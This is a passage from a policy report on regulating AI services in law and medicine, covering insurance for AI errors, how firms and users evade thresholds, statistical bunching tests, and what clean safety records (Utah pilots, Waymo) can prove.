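These figures leave out the excess, the part of a claim that the firm itself pays. With an excess of £5,000 for each claim, the firm would owe its clients the full £4 million, because each loss is below the excess. If it didn't pay within 30 days, the clients could require the insurer to pay instead. The clients would be protected, but the firm could still go bankrupt. Firms and insurers may agree to combine claims when applying the excess, which would avoid this.

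Insurers are also unsure how their policies apply to AI. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, summarise a Lloyd's Market Association report on professional insurance. The report warned that repeated errors by one AI tool could count as one claim or many. It also noted that an insurer might cover a professional's failure to spot a language model's mistake but not a fault in the firm's own software. A firm that stopped reviewing its system's work could therefore find it harder to show it was covered.

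Some insurers have gone further and excluded AI altogether, as Berkley has in several of its business policies. Insurers would find it hard to do this in a solicitor's compulsory policy, because the SRA allows only a fixed list of exclusions, but they could still raise the premium or decline to insure the firm. The head of Testudo, a company that sells insurance for generative AI, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that traditional underwriters were worried about covering a risk "that they don't really understand". Testudo benefits from that worry, but the Lloyd's report lends the claim some support.

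Even generous insurance covers only harm for which the firm is legally liable. In England, people can rarely sue the other side's solicitor for negligence. Someone who pays a debt they don't owe may be able to recover the money from the creditor, but probably not from the AI firm or its insurer. The judgment-proof problem is worse for these people, because the firm may owe them nothing even if it has plenty of money.

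Many clients with a good claim may never make one. A creditor who loses a £2,000 case may assume it was weak. Even after years of publicity and a Royal Commission, the number of people registered for the 2026 Robodebt settlement was less than a third of the number wrongly accused, though some of the accused may not have been eligible.

### Utah's insurance terms

Utah takes a looser approach than the SRA by letting companies self-insure instead of buying malpractice cover. Its AI office says any policy must explicitly cover AI-related clinical risks, and companies must have their arrangements in place before they enroll any patients. Companies also may not use their terms of service to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The office's public guidance does not specify a minimum amount of cover.

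Doctronic's agreement is even less specific. It requires the company to have the "financial resources" to use its system responsibly and to protect the state's AI office and licensing division from claims arising from the pilot. It doesn't expressly require insurance, but it lets the office prescribe further safeguards. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

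The self-insurance option is a weak point. A large hospital group that self-insures can have a substantial reserve for future claims, but a start-up with no required reserve may offer little more than a promise to pay. The judgment-proof problem therefore remains, and the firms with the least money have the most reason to choose this option.

Medical harm also makes it harder to decide how much insurance is enough. One patient with a serious bleed could have a larger claim than hundreds of disappointed creditors, so a policy would have to cover a single severe injury as well as a fault that affected many patients. It is also unclear who would have to pay. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for problems with it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, told Marketplace that courts had not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility.

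### Tying the total to the cover

A regulator could deal with much of this by adding an aggregate cap and basing it on the firm's insurance. The largest plausible loss from one fault should be no more than the insurance would pay if all the claims counted as one. If f is the share of cases that one fault could affect and C is the cover, the limit on the number of cases is:

n ≤ C ÷ (f × s)

With £3 million of cover, this gives the following limits:

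| Share of claims one fault could affect | Limit if each error costs £2,000 | Limit if each error costs £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30,000 claims | 6,000 claims |
| 10% | 15,000 claims | 3,000 claims |
| 50% | 3,000 claims | 600 claims |
| 100% | 1,500 claims | 300 claims |

The service with 20,000 claims would be too large for its insurance unless it could show that no single fault would affect more than 7.5% of them. It could lower that share by trying each update on a small group of claims first. This would help with faults that show up quickly, but not with a mistake that had been in the system from the start.

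The regulator would need to base the limit on how many cases the firm handles before anyone is likely to discover a fault. A yearly limit would be too generous if nobody discovered faults for three years. A firm with frequent independent checks could reasonably handle more cases on the same insurance.

Existing aggregate caps are simpler. Australia's exemption for financial firms sets the same total for every firm, and the US limit on exempt robotaxis counts vehicles. Neither total rises with the amount of insurance a firm buys. Accountants' compulsory insurance comes closer to such a link. The minimum cover for some firms is two and a half times their fee income, subject to a floor, according to Lockton's *The advantages of solicitors' minimum terms and conditions*.

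Fees would be a poor guide to how much cover an AI service needs, though, because automation makes the work so cheap. A firm that sent 20,000 formal letters at Garfield's price of £7.50 would earn £150,000. The accountants' formula would set its cover at £375,000 before applying the floor, but the debts in those letters, at £2,000 each, would total £40 million. The regulator would do better to base the cover on the total value of the cases.

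Insurance on this scale would make the service more expensive. In the example, the expected loss is £20 per claim, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover bad years and its own costs. That is a modest addition to a £400 bill for preparing a contested case, but a large one for a creditor who only wants a £7.50 letter. It would also be easier for established firms than for start-ups to buy more cover or set aside their own money.

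Some of the extra cost would pay for better safety. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that insurers have started asking how firms use and control AI, and that firms with strong controls are likely to get better terms. An insurer with £3 million at risk has good reason to check the answers. But if insurers can't yet judge the risk, they may refuse careful firms along with careless ones.

An aggregate cap would also force services to turn people away. If one fault could affect every claim, the service with £3 million of cover could accept only 1,500 of its 20,000 claims. The other 18,500 creditors would have to find help elsewhere, and many would probably give up on recovering their debts.

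## How firms and users get around a limit

People close to a limit have the strongest reason to adjust something to get under it, and often the easiest means. A creditor who is owed £10,500 is just over Garfield's limit and could claim a little less. A hobbyist has to register a drone that weighs 260 g, but its maker could bring it under the limit by removing 11 g.

Some of these adjustments are what the regulator wanted. For example, a weight threshold that pushes makers towards lighter drones is working, because a lighter drone does less damage when it falls. Evasion, by contrast, changes the measurement or the label without reducing the harm.

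Drones that weigh 249 g are mostly a welcome response to the 250 g threshold. In the formula behind that threshold, the energy of a falling drone rises with the square of its weight, because a heavier drone also falls faster. A maker who cut a 300 g model to 249 g without changing its shape would reduce that energy by about 31%. But the threshold gives the maker no reason to cut further to 200 g, and the gain would be less clear if the maker saved the weight by leaving out propeller guards. An owner can also push a 249 g drone over the threshold by clipping on a light.

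### Splitting a case and understating its value

A builder with an unpaid invoice for £90,000 might try to bring nine claims for £10,000 each. English courts can stop this under a rule that goes back to *Henderson v Henderson* in 1843, which lets a judge throw out a claim that the builder should have brought in an earlier case.

The rule is weaker when the builder did nine separate jobs for the same customer. Each contract creates its own debt, so suing separately on each may be legitimate. The real stakes could still be £90,000, because the customer may be withholding payment over one defect that runs through all the work. If the system misjudges that defence in one case, it will probably misjudge it in all nine.

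A firm can also split its system instead of its cases. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for choosing between job applicants. A developer might divide such a tool into one module that reads CVs, one that scores skills and one that sorts the scores, and then argue that each performs only a minor task. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat the modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The guidelines would treat AI agents that coordinate their actions the same way. The law firm Slaughter and May describes this as a way to prevent firms from designing their systems to avoid the rules.

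Understating a value is easiest when the person who wants lighter treatment also supplies the figure. A creditor who claims only £10,000 of a £10,500 debt gives up £500, whereas someone who lowers an estimate gives up nothing. In July 2006 the Czech Republic began letting public bodies choose which firms to invite to bid for a contract if its estimated value was below a threshold. Above the threshold, they had to let any firm compete. The public bodies made the estimates themselves before any bids came in, and many of the estimates were just under the threshold.

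Patients can also understate their symptoms. Someone who wants her blood thinner soon may learn that reporting a nosebleed sends her request to a doctor, and answer "no" next time. A firm can enforce a maximum claim or a list of drugs with ordinary software, which users can't persuade to ignore its rules as they might a chatbot. But this doesn't prevent false answers, which only a medical record or an examination would expose.

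### Relabelling autonomy

On 14 December 2016, Uber launched a self-driving car service in San Francisco, with an employee behind each wheel. The same day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop because it had no permit to test autonomous vehicles. Uber replied that it didn't need one, because its cars could not drive themselves continuously (FenderBender, 2016). It also compared its technology to the driver assistance already on sale in ordinary cars (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*).

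Uber was probably right that its cars still needed human help, but that is normal for cars under test, and the permit was for testing. Uber's reading would also have given the least reliable systems the lightest rules, since a car that often needed human help would count as less "autonomous" than one that rarely did.

The California Attorney General (2016) wrote to Uber on 16 December, pointing out that 20 other companies had obtained the permit. Uber refused again that day, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016). On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them off the road, as DW's *Uber in SF squabble* (2016) reported. The DMV said it had issued the registrations improperly, because nobody had marked the cars as test vehicles. It therefore didn't have to wait for a court to decide what "autonomous" meant,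 whereas a regulator with power only over autonomous vehicles would have faced a much longer dispute.

Putting a person at the wheel of a self-driving car doesn't remove the danger. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety operator sat in the driver's seat.

Tesla has long relied on a similar distinction. It sold software under the name Full Self-Driving but classed it as level 2 driver assistance, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. The classification describes the driver's duty, but it is little evidence of how closely drivers actually watch. A company also can't use it for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

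The SRA said Garfield's system was not autonomous because the client approves every step. A firm could keep such a step just to avoid being classed as autonomous, long after users had stopped reading what they approved. The approval rate and the time users spend on each approval would help a regulator detect this.

### Relabelling purpose

Whoop makes a wearable fitness tracker with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which gives a daily estimate of the user's blood pressure. On 14 July 2025 the FDA sent the company a warning letter. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) explains that the agency considered the feature a medical device that Whoop was selling without clearance or approval. Whoop said the feature was for wellness, and the FDA leaves low-risk wellness products alone.

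The FDA rejected Whoop's wellness label for two reasons. First, Whoop had advertised "medical-grade" insights, which the agency took as a sign of a medical purpose, according to Orrick's *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025). Second, even a product intended purely for wellness had to be low-risk, and the FDA said that estimating blood pressure was not. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025) recounts the agency's concern that a wrong reading could lead someone to delay treatment or go without it. Whoop publicly disagreed the next day.

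In January 2026, according to SGB Online, the FDA revised its wellness policy to accept that blood pressure features used solely for wellness need not be regulated as devices. Whoop also changed its product and labelling. In June the FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) to the company stated that the agency did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version.

It is hard to say whether this was evasion or vindication. The letter doesn't describe Whoop's changes, which may have made users less likely to rely on a reading. If Whoop changed only the wording, the risk that the FDA described in 2025 remains, because a falsely normal number can reassure someone with high blood pressure whatever the company calls it. Politics may also have mattered. Weeks before the warning letter, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to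 use wearables.

### Firms that classify themselves

Under the AI Act, a developer can take its own system out of the high-risk class. An annex to the act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke (2026) has published with the July 2026 changes marked, keeps all four. Freshfields gives examples from the Commission's draft guidelines of where each exemption would end:

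| The system is intended to | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting documents into preset categories | Scoring documents as more or less useful |
| Improve work a human has finished | Flagging contradictions in it | Reaching a materially different result |
| Detect patterns in past human decisions | Spotting unusual hiring decisions | Also evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
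| Prepare for a human assessment | Indexing and searching files | Recommending a decision |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. For other systems, the developer assesses whether the system is high-risk, writes down the assessment before the system goes on sale and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, but nobody has to approve it first.

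The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendments would have dropped the registration requirement, and the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability, according to Taylor Wessing. Without registration, an authority would have had no list of the systems that developers had exempted. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* keeps the requirement but reduces the information that developers must supply.

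The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also block some of the workarounds that Uber and Whoop tried. A developer could not escape the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. DLA Piper (2026) notes that this matters for general-purpose products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, which customers can apply to almost anything. Adding a human overseer does not change a system's class either, although the human's role can support an argument that the system only does preparatory work. That leaves developers some room to describe a recommendation as preparation.

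For AI built into products, the developer decides whether its system has a safety function, but the act also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its stated purpose. Freshfields gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is meant to save energy, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

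The guidelines are still a draft and will not bind the courts. The high-risk rules for the listed uses will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is therefore too early to know how many developers will exempt themselves or how many will do so correctly.

### Measuring evasion

People who misstate a value rarely admit it, but together they leave a pattern. If many of them move their cases from just above a limit to just below it, there will be too many cases on one side and too few on the other. Economists measure this bunching in four steps:

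1. Sort the cases into narrow bands of value and count the cases in each band.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands just below the threshold. The curve estimates how many cases there would be without the threshold.
3. Subtract the curve from the actual counts in the bands left out. The difference is the excess.
4. Compare the excess with the gap above the threshold, where the actual counts should fall below the curve.

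If Cⱼ is the actual number of cases in band j and Ĉⱼ is the number on the curve, the excess B and its relative size b are:

B = Σ(Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)

b = B ÷ (average Ĉⱼ)

Both cover only the bands just below the threshold. A b of 2 means that the surplus cases would fill two ordinary bands.

The number of claims missing above the limit shows where the extra claims below it came from. If 100 extra claims appear below £10,000 and 100 are missing above it, creditors have probably been reducing their claims to stay under the limit. If only 30 are missing, most of the extra claims must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from creditors who would not otherwise have sued.

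Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, applied the method to the Czech reform, using data on more than 45,000 public purchases between 2005 and 2010, worth about US$52 billion. For construction, they used bands of 250,000 Czech crowns (about US$12,500) and left out the three bands below the threshold. They assumed the surplus in those bands had come from above the threshold and raised the curve there until the totals matched.

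| Type of contract | Excess contracts (B) | Relative size (b) | Rise in the last band after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 9.4 | 156% |
| Goods | 282 | 2.0 | 113% |
| Services | 501 | 3.0 | 182% |

Judging by the construction figures, an ordinary band would have held about 62 contracts, so the three bands below the threshold should have held around 190. They actually held about 770. Across all three types, the surplus came to 11% of the contracts that public bodies awarded through the new procedure.

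A smooth curve can mislead because people like round numbers, and many honest invoices are for exactly £10,000. The last column of the table therefore compares the same bands before and after the reform, since a preference for round numbers would have existed before the reform too. These estimates are smaller but still large. Palguta and Pertold also checked whether the construction spike rose with prices, as it would if governments just needed many projects of about that size. It stayed at the legal threshold between 2007 and 2010.

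Bunching shows that people responded to a threshold, but it doesn't show why. An official might have underestimated a contract's value to save the public body time, to save themselves effort or to help a friend's company. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, tried to separate these motives by looking at which firms won the contracts. Czech law then let companies issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificate, so their owners could stay anonymous. Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to such firms. This is strong evidence that some officials were hiding something, because anonymous ownership doesn't make a firm better at the work.

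Bunching is not always a sign of corruption. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, also found substantial manipulation just below thresholds for Italian public works, which increased the use of procedures that give officials discretion. They note that rules against such discretion may limit the misuse of public money but also make government less effective. A regulator who found many claims at £9,950 would therefore need to examine those claims before calling the bunching abuse.

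The Czech study also contains a warning about comparing cases just below a threshold with cases just above it. Researchers often do this on the assumption that chance decided which side each case fell on, but that assumption fails if people chose their side. A regulator who compared an AI system's £9,900 claims with solicitors' £10,100 claims might be comparing creditors who reduced their claims to get under the limit with creditors who refused to.

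### The data a regulator would need

No regulator of AI services appears to publish the figures for such a test. For a money limit, the test would require the value of every case, or at least counts in narrow bands, ideally from before and after the limit took effect. Garfield has published the number of claims and their approximate range of values, and Utah has published percentages for Doctronic.

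Garfield would also have too few claims, for now, to show bunching just below the limit. If its 600 claims were spread evenly up to £10,000, each £250 band would hold 15. Chance would often move that by four in either direction, so the top band would need at least 23 or so to stand out. Small debts are probably more common than large ones, which would leave even fewer claims near the limit.

The county courts handle far more claims, and the doubling of their small claims limit to £10,000 in 2013 offers a natural experiment. If the limit caused claims to bunch just below it, the bunching should have moved when the limit did. Researchers could then compare Garfield's claims with everyone else's to see whether its users more often claim less than they are owed to stay under the limit. Many would do so anyway, because the court's own rules make a £9,900 claim cheaper to pursue than a £10,100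 one.

Limits without a number, such as "not a blood thinner", need a different test because there is no band just below them to examine. Doctronic could count how often patients whose requests went to a doctor come back and answer the same question differently. For the AI Act, the EU database will at least show how many systems developers have exempted in each field. If developers had exempted nearly every recruitment tool as "preparatory", regulators would have good reason to check some of those exemptions.

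### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence against splitting is to add related cases together. The Czech rules did this by making officials estimate the value of a whole project rather than each contract. This stopped officials from splitting a project to stay under a limit, but they could still underestimate its value. Someone also has to decide which cases are related, which the Supreme Court found difficult even for two holiday resorts. A strict rule would shut out honest users, such as a builder whose regular customer owes him for three unconnected jobs of £4,000 each.

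Regulators can also make duties rise gradually, so that people gain less by staying just under a limit. Suppose a solicitor would charge £2,000 to recover a £10,500 debt. Under a fixed limit of £10,000, a creditor who gives up £500 can use the AI service and avoid that bill. If the service could instead take larger claims, a solicitor might have to check a share of the claims at each value, equal to that value divided by £20,000. The share would be 50% at £10,000 and 52.5% at £10,500. If each check costs £40, reducing the claim to £10,000 saves an average of £1, so the creditor has little reason to give up £500.

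The gradual rule is harder to explain, and the firm needs enough solicitors for the larger claims. Where the value is only an estimate, the rule also gives everyone a slight reason to guess low. An investigator would see no spike in the estimates, because the low guesses would be spread across cases of every size.

Having the regulator classify services stops firms from choosing their own labels. This works better for purposes and levels of autonomy than for sums of money, which a clerk can check. But it is slow. The SRA took eight months over one small law firm, and the EU would have to examine every system that a developer now exempts with a form. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, compromises by letting authorities reclassify a system later and fine a developer who misclassified it to avoid the rules. How well this deters developers will depend on how many systems the authorities review.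 The Whoop case also suggests that a regulator can change its own classification within a year.

Audits are cheaper if they concentrate on cases near the limit. Based on the Czech figures, an auditor picking at random from all the contracts under the lighter procedure would find a manipulated estimate about one time in nine, compared with roughly one time in two in the three bands just below the threshold. Officials who knew this would estimate a little lower, so the auditor would need to vary the range and take some cases from well below it. Honest people near the limit, including the creditor who really is owed £9,950, would also face more checks than anyone else.

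## What a clean record below the limit can prove

Suppose a prescribing service honestly stays within its limits and harms nobody in its first 250 renewals. A very dangerous service would be unlikely to achieve that record, but one that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 would achieve it most of the time.

If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is:

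(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 1,000 and n at 250, the chance is 78%. To see what a clean record rules out, statisticians look for the failure rate that would have left only a 5% chance of such a record. This rate is the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut on the right, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For the numbers of cases in Utah's pilots, the formula gives:

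| Clean cases | Where the number comes from | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 cases would have this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's first stage, in one published account | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | Doctronic's first phase | 1.2% | 78% |
| 600 | Nolla's first two stages | 0.5% | 55% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic's first two phases, as first planned | 0.24% | 29% |
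| 30,000 | No pilot | 0.01% | Almost none |

A bound of 1.2% might be enough for a skin cream whose worst common effect is a rash. For a blood thinner, a regulator might want evidence that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 renewals, which takes about 30,000 clean cases.

One failure in 250 cases raises the upper bound only from 1.2% to about 1.9%. The bound doesn't give the probability that the system is safe, which depends partly on what the regulator had reason to believe before the first case.

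### 250 in all or 250 in each group

Utah's original rule for Doctronic counted all drugs together. If ten of the first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners, a clean record would have shown only that the failure rate for blood thinners was below 26%. It would still have looked reassuring overall because the other 240 prescriptions were mostly for safer drugs.

The revised rule, with 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, lowers the bound for each group to 1.2%. It is also a sensible way to handle new medicines. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hoped to add diabetes and weight-loss drugs once the system had proved safe. If Utah treated these as a new group, their count would start from zero, whatever the record with cholesterol tablets.

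The revised rule still has two gaps. If a group mixes drugs with very different risks, the same problem recurs within that group. With many groups, a bad one may also pass by luck. If ten groups each had a true failure rate of 1.2%, each would have a 5% chance of a clean record, and the chance that at least one had a clean record would be about 40%.

### When the cases are not what they seem

The rule of three holds only if the cases are independent, the system stays the same and somebody notices every failure. Each condition is doubtful for a licensed AI service.

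Prescriptions to the same person are not independent. Pavelle described repeat use as "off the charts", with many patients coming back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 250 prescriptions went to 100 patients, and each patient's prescriptions tended to go right or wrong together, the evidence would be closer to 100 cases than to 250, and the bound would be about 3%.

Dependence between tests matters even more in a long record. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares confidence in a system with and without the assumption of independence. The two are almost the same at first. As the clean record grows, an assessor who assumes independence becomes nearly certain that the system is safe, while one who allows for correlation may eventually become less confident, because a very long run of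 successes can be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that confidence doesn't decline in this way if the system might have no faults at all. This exception could apply to a very simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, but it is little help with a language model.

Missed failures have a simpler effect. If a company learns of only a fraction d of its failures, the bound becomes roughly:

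3 ÷ (n × d)

After 250 clean renewals, a company that hears about only one in five serious failures would need to raise its upper bound on the serious failure rate from 1.2% to 6%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies key figures in companies' monthly reports, starting with safety. But a patient who starts bleeding six weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital where no one has heard of Doctronic, and an audit of the company's files would not find her case. To find such cases, the state would have to contact patients some months later or match the renewals against hospital records.

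Small losses are the least likely to be reported. If a debt service's careless drafting cost 1,000 creditors £100 each, they would lose £100,000 in total, and perhaps none would complain. A stakes cap therefore makes the record look cleaner partly by keeping losses below the level at which people bother to report them.

### Agreement and harm

Utah's main published measure is how often doctors agree with the system. The rate of agreement can change without the amount of harm changing, and vice versa.

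Suppose doctors review 1,000 renewals and object to 50 because a laboratory result is missing, while two of the renewals they approve lead to serious bleeds. The agreement rate is 95% and the rate of serious harm is 0.2%. If the company then puts every result on file, agreement could rise to 100% without preventing either bleed. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish objections that prevent harm from those that only correct paperwork.

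The reviewers' employer matters because a little leniency can lift a system over a threshold, such as the 95% agreement that Utah's newer pilots need. If 7% of a system's recommendations deserve an objection and reviewers let a third of those pass, the agreement rate is just over 95%. Nobody has shown that Doctronic's doctors are lenient, but an agreement rate can't rule it out. A regulator could measure leniency directly by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

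The newer pilots must also miss no "hard stops", the rules that block certain patients, such as those who are pregnant, across hundreds of cases. This measure is more closely tied to harm, but the total number of cases overstates the evidence, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop test the rules. If 300 people use the service and only 30 of them should trigger one, a perfect score is 30 clean cases, and the upper bound on the rate of missed stops is about 9.5%. Testers can fill much of this gap with simulated patients, since they can easily invent thousands who are pregnant or have failing kidneys. Utah says that independent auditors will stress-test these rules. Real patients may still describe their condition in ways the testers didn't think of.

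### Fewer accidents, less evidence

A cap that works well prevents most of the injuries a regulator could use to estimate how dangerous a system is. Suppose a system would seriously harm one person in 1,000 without a cap and one in 100,000 with one. In 10,000 cases without the cap, a regulator would expect ten serious injuries, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. With the cap, the expected number is 0.1. The system would have a 90% chance of a clean record, but a system ten times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance of one.

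The usual alternative to waiting for more cases is to count less serious events. Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, such as injuries, from leading indicators, such as near misses and the number of times a human had to take over. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes combining tests, field data and near misses into a separate estimate for each kind of situation, because it is impractical to demonstrate that catastrophes are rare from distance alone. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so estimates of their rate become precise much sooner. However, it is hard to establish how many near misses correspond to one injury, and that ratio may differ between an AI system and the people it replaces.

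Records of minor failures also need to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by not intervening when there is. If the log records only that it failed four times, an assessor can't tell how many of the failures were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For a prescribing system, the equivalent mistake would be to combine unnecessary escalations and unsafe renewals in a single error rate.

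### The 275 million miles

Road deaths are the best-known example of an event too rare to measure in advance. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed no more people per mile than the average American driver. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recounts this result. The figure again comes from the rule of three, applied to a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would have needed more than 12 years to drive that far.

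The calculation was a good argument against relying on test drives alone, but it is now partly out of date. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Reaching 275 million won't settle the question about deaths, because the calculation requires that nobody has died, and Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category. Waymo has driven enough miles to compare injuries, but it says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

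### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal government, regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so the company weights the human figures towards the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers don't report to the police.

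Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals as charts. The last column below applies its exact Poisson method to the approximate number of crashes that its figures imply, and treats the human rate as known exactly:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
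| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The widest interval is for the most serious crashes, because Waymo had only about three, compared with the 58 human drivers would have had over the same distance. Even the cautious end of that interval is a large improvement. The result for all injuries has also been stable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-only crash data*, which Waymo published in 2024, found 80% fewer injury crashes over the company's first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

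Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. But the comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

Results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so having none is strong evidence. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and average human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

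Waymo's figures also show why minor events can be a poor guide to serious ones. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or death, while Waymo has about 60. Using the human ratio to predict Waymo's serious crashes would have given about ten, but there were three. This error happened to be on the cautious side, but a different system could have very few minor crashes and an occasional terrible one.

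The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written accounts of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They removed about a quarter, mostly because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. For the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

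IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash and different years, but part of the gap probably comes from the choice of human drivers for comparison. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusted for its cars' heavy use of the busiest streets.

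Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but no federal rule requires other companies to, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. The government also changed its reporting threshold in June 2025, so older and newer counts of minor crashes are hard to compare. The president of the IIHS said the present system "isn't good enough" for monitoring a large expansion. To use a licensee's record as evidence, a regulator would need to require reports of total cases or miles, as well as failures, from the start.

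### Starting from what the regulator already believes

Before a service handles its first case, a regulator usually knows something about it, such as how the company tested it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the service's record. The usual form requires the regulator to say how likely every possible failure rate is, and few people could defend such a detailed answer.

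Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In one version, the regulator gives only P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini used it in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) to work out how far a clean record justifies further use, and extended it to growing fleets the following year.

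Suppose a system has had T cases without a mishap and the regulator is considering k times as many more. If the system does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got through the first T cases anyway. The probability that the next kT cases are also clean is:

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x]

The regulator doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest probability of no mishap. With P at 90% and k at 5, that value is about 0.7, and the probability is 94%. This is the worst case because a more severe fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a milder one would probably take longer to cause one.

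The required prior belief rises with the amount of new exposure and with the confidence the regulator wants, as Bishop and colleagues calculated:

| New cases, as a multiple of past clean cases | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record below the cap can make a regulator more confident that a modest increase in the cap would be safe. The record is too short to add much confidence in a very large increase, so nearly all of that confidence has to come from the regulator's prior belief.

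Bishop and colleagues give an example with test cars. The decision-maker is 80% confident at the start that the cars are safe enough and wants 90% confidence of no mishap in each new period. This allows three times as much driving as the cars have already done:

| Month | Cars | Total driven by the end, in car-months | Further driving then allowed, in car-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
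| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the allowance lasts 4.3 months and grows as long as nothing goes wrong. If the fleet keeps growing, the allowance runs out sooner. A record that would support five more years for a fleet of constant size supports only about a year and a half for one that has been adding cars at a steady rate for a year and still is. A regulator using this method would therefore have to control growth as well as count mishaps.

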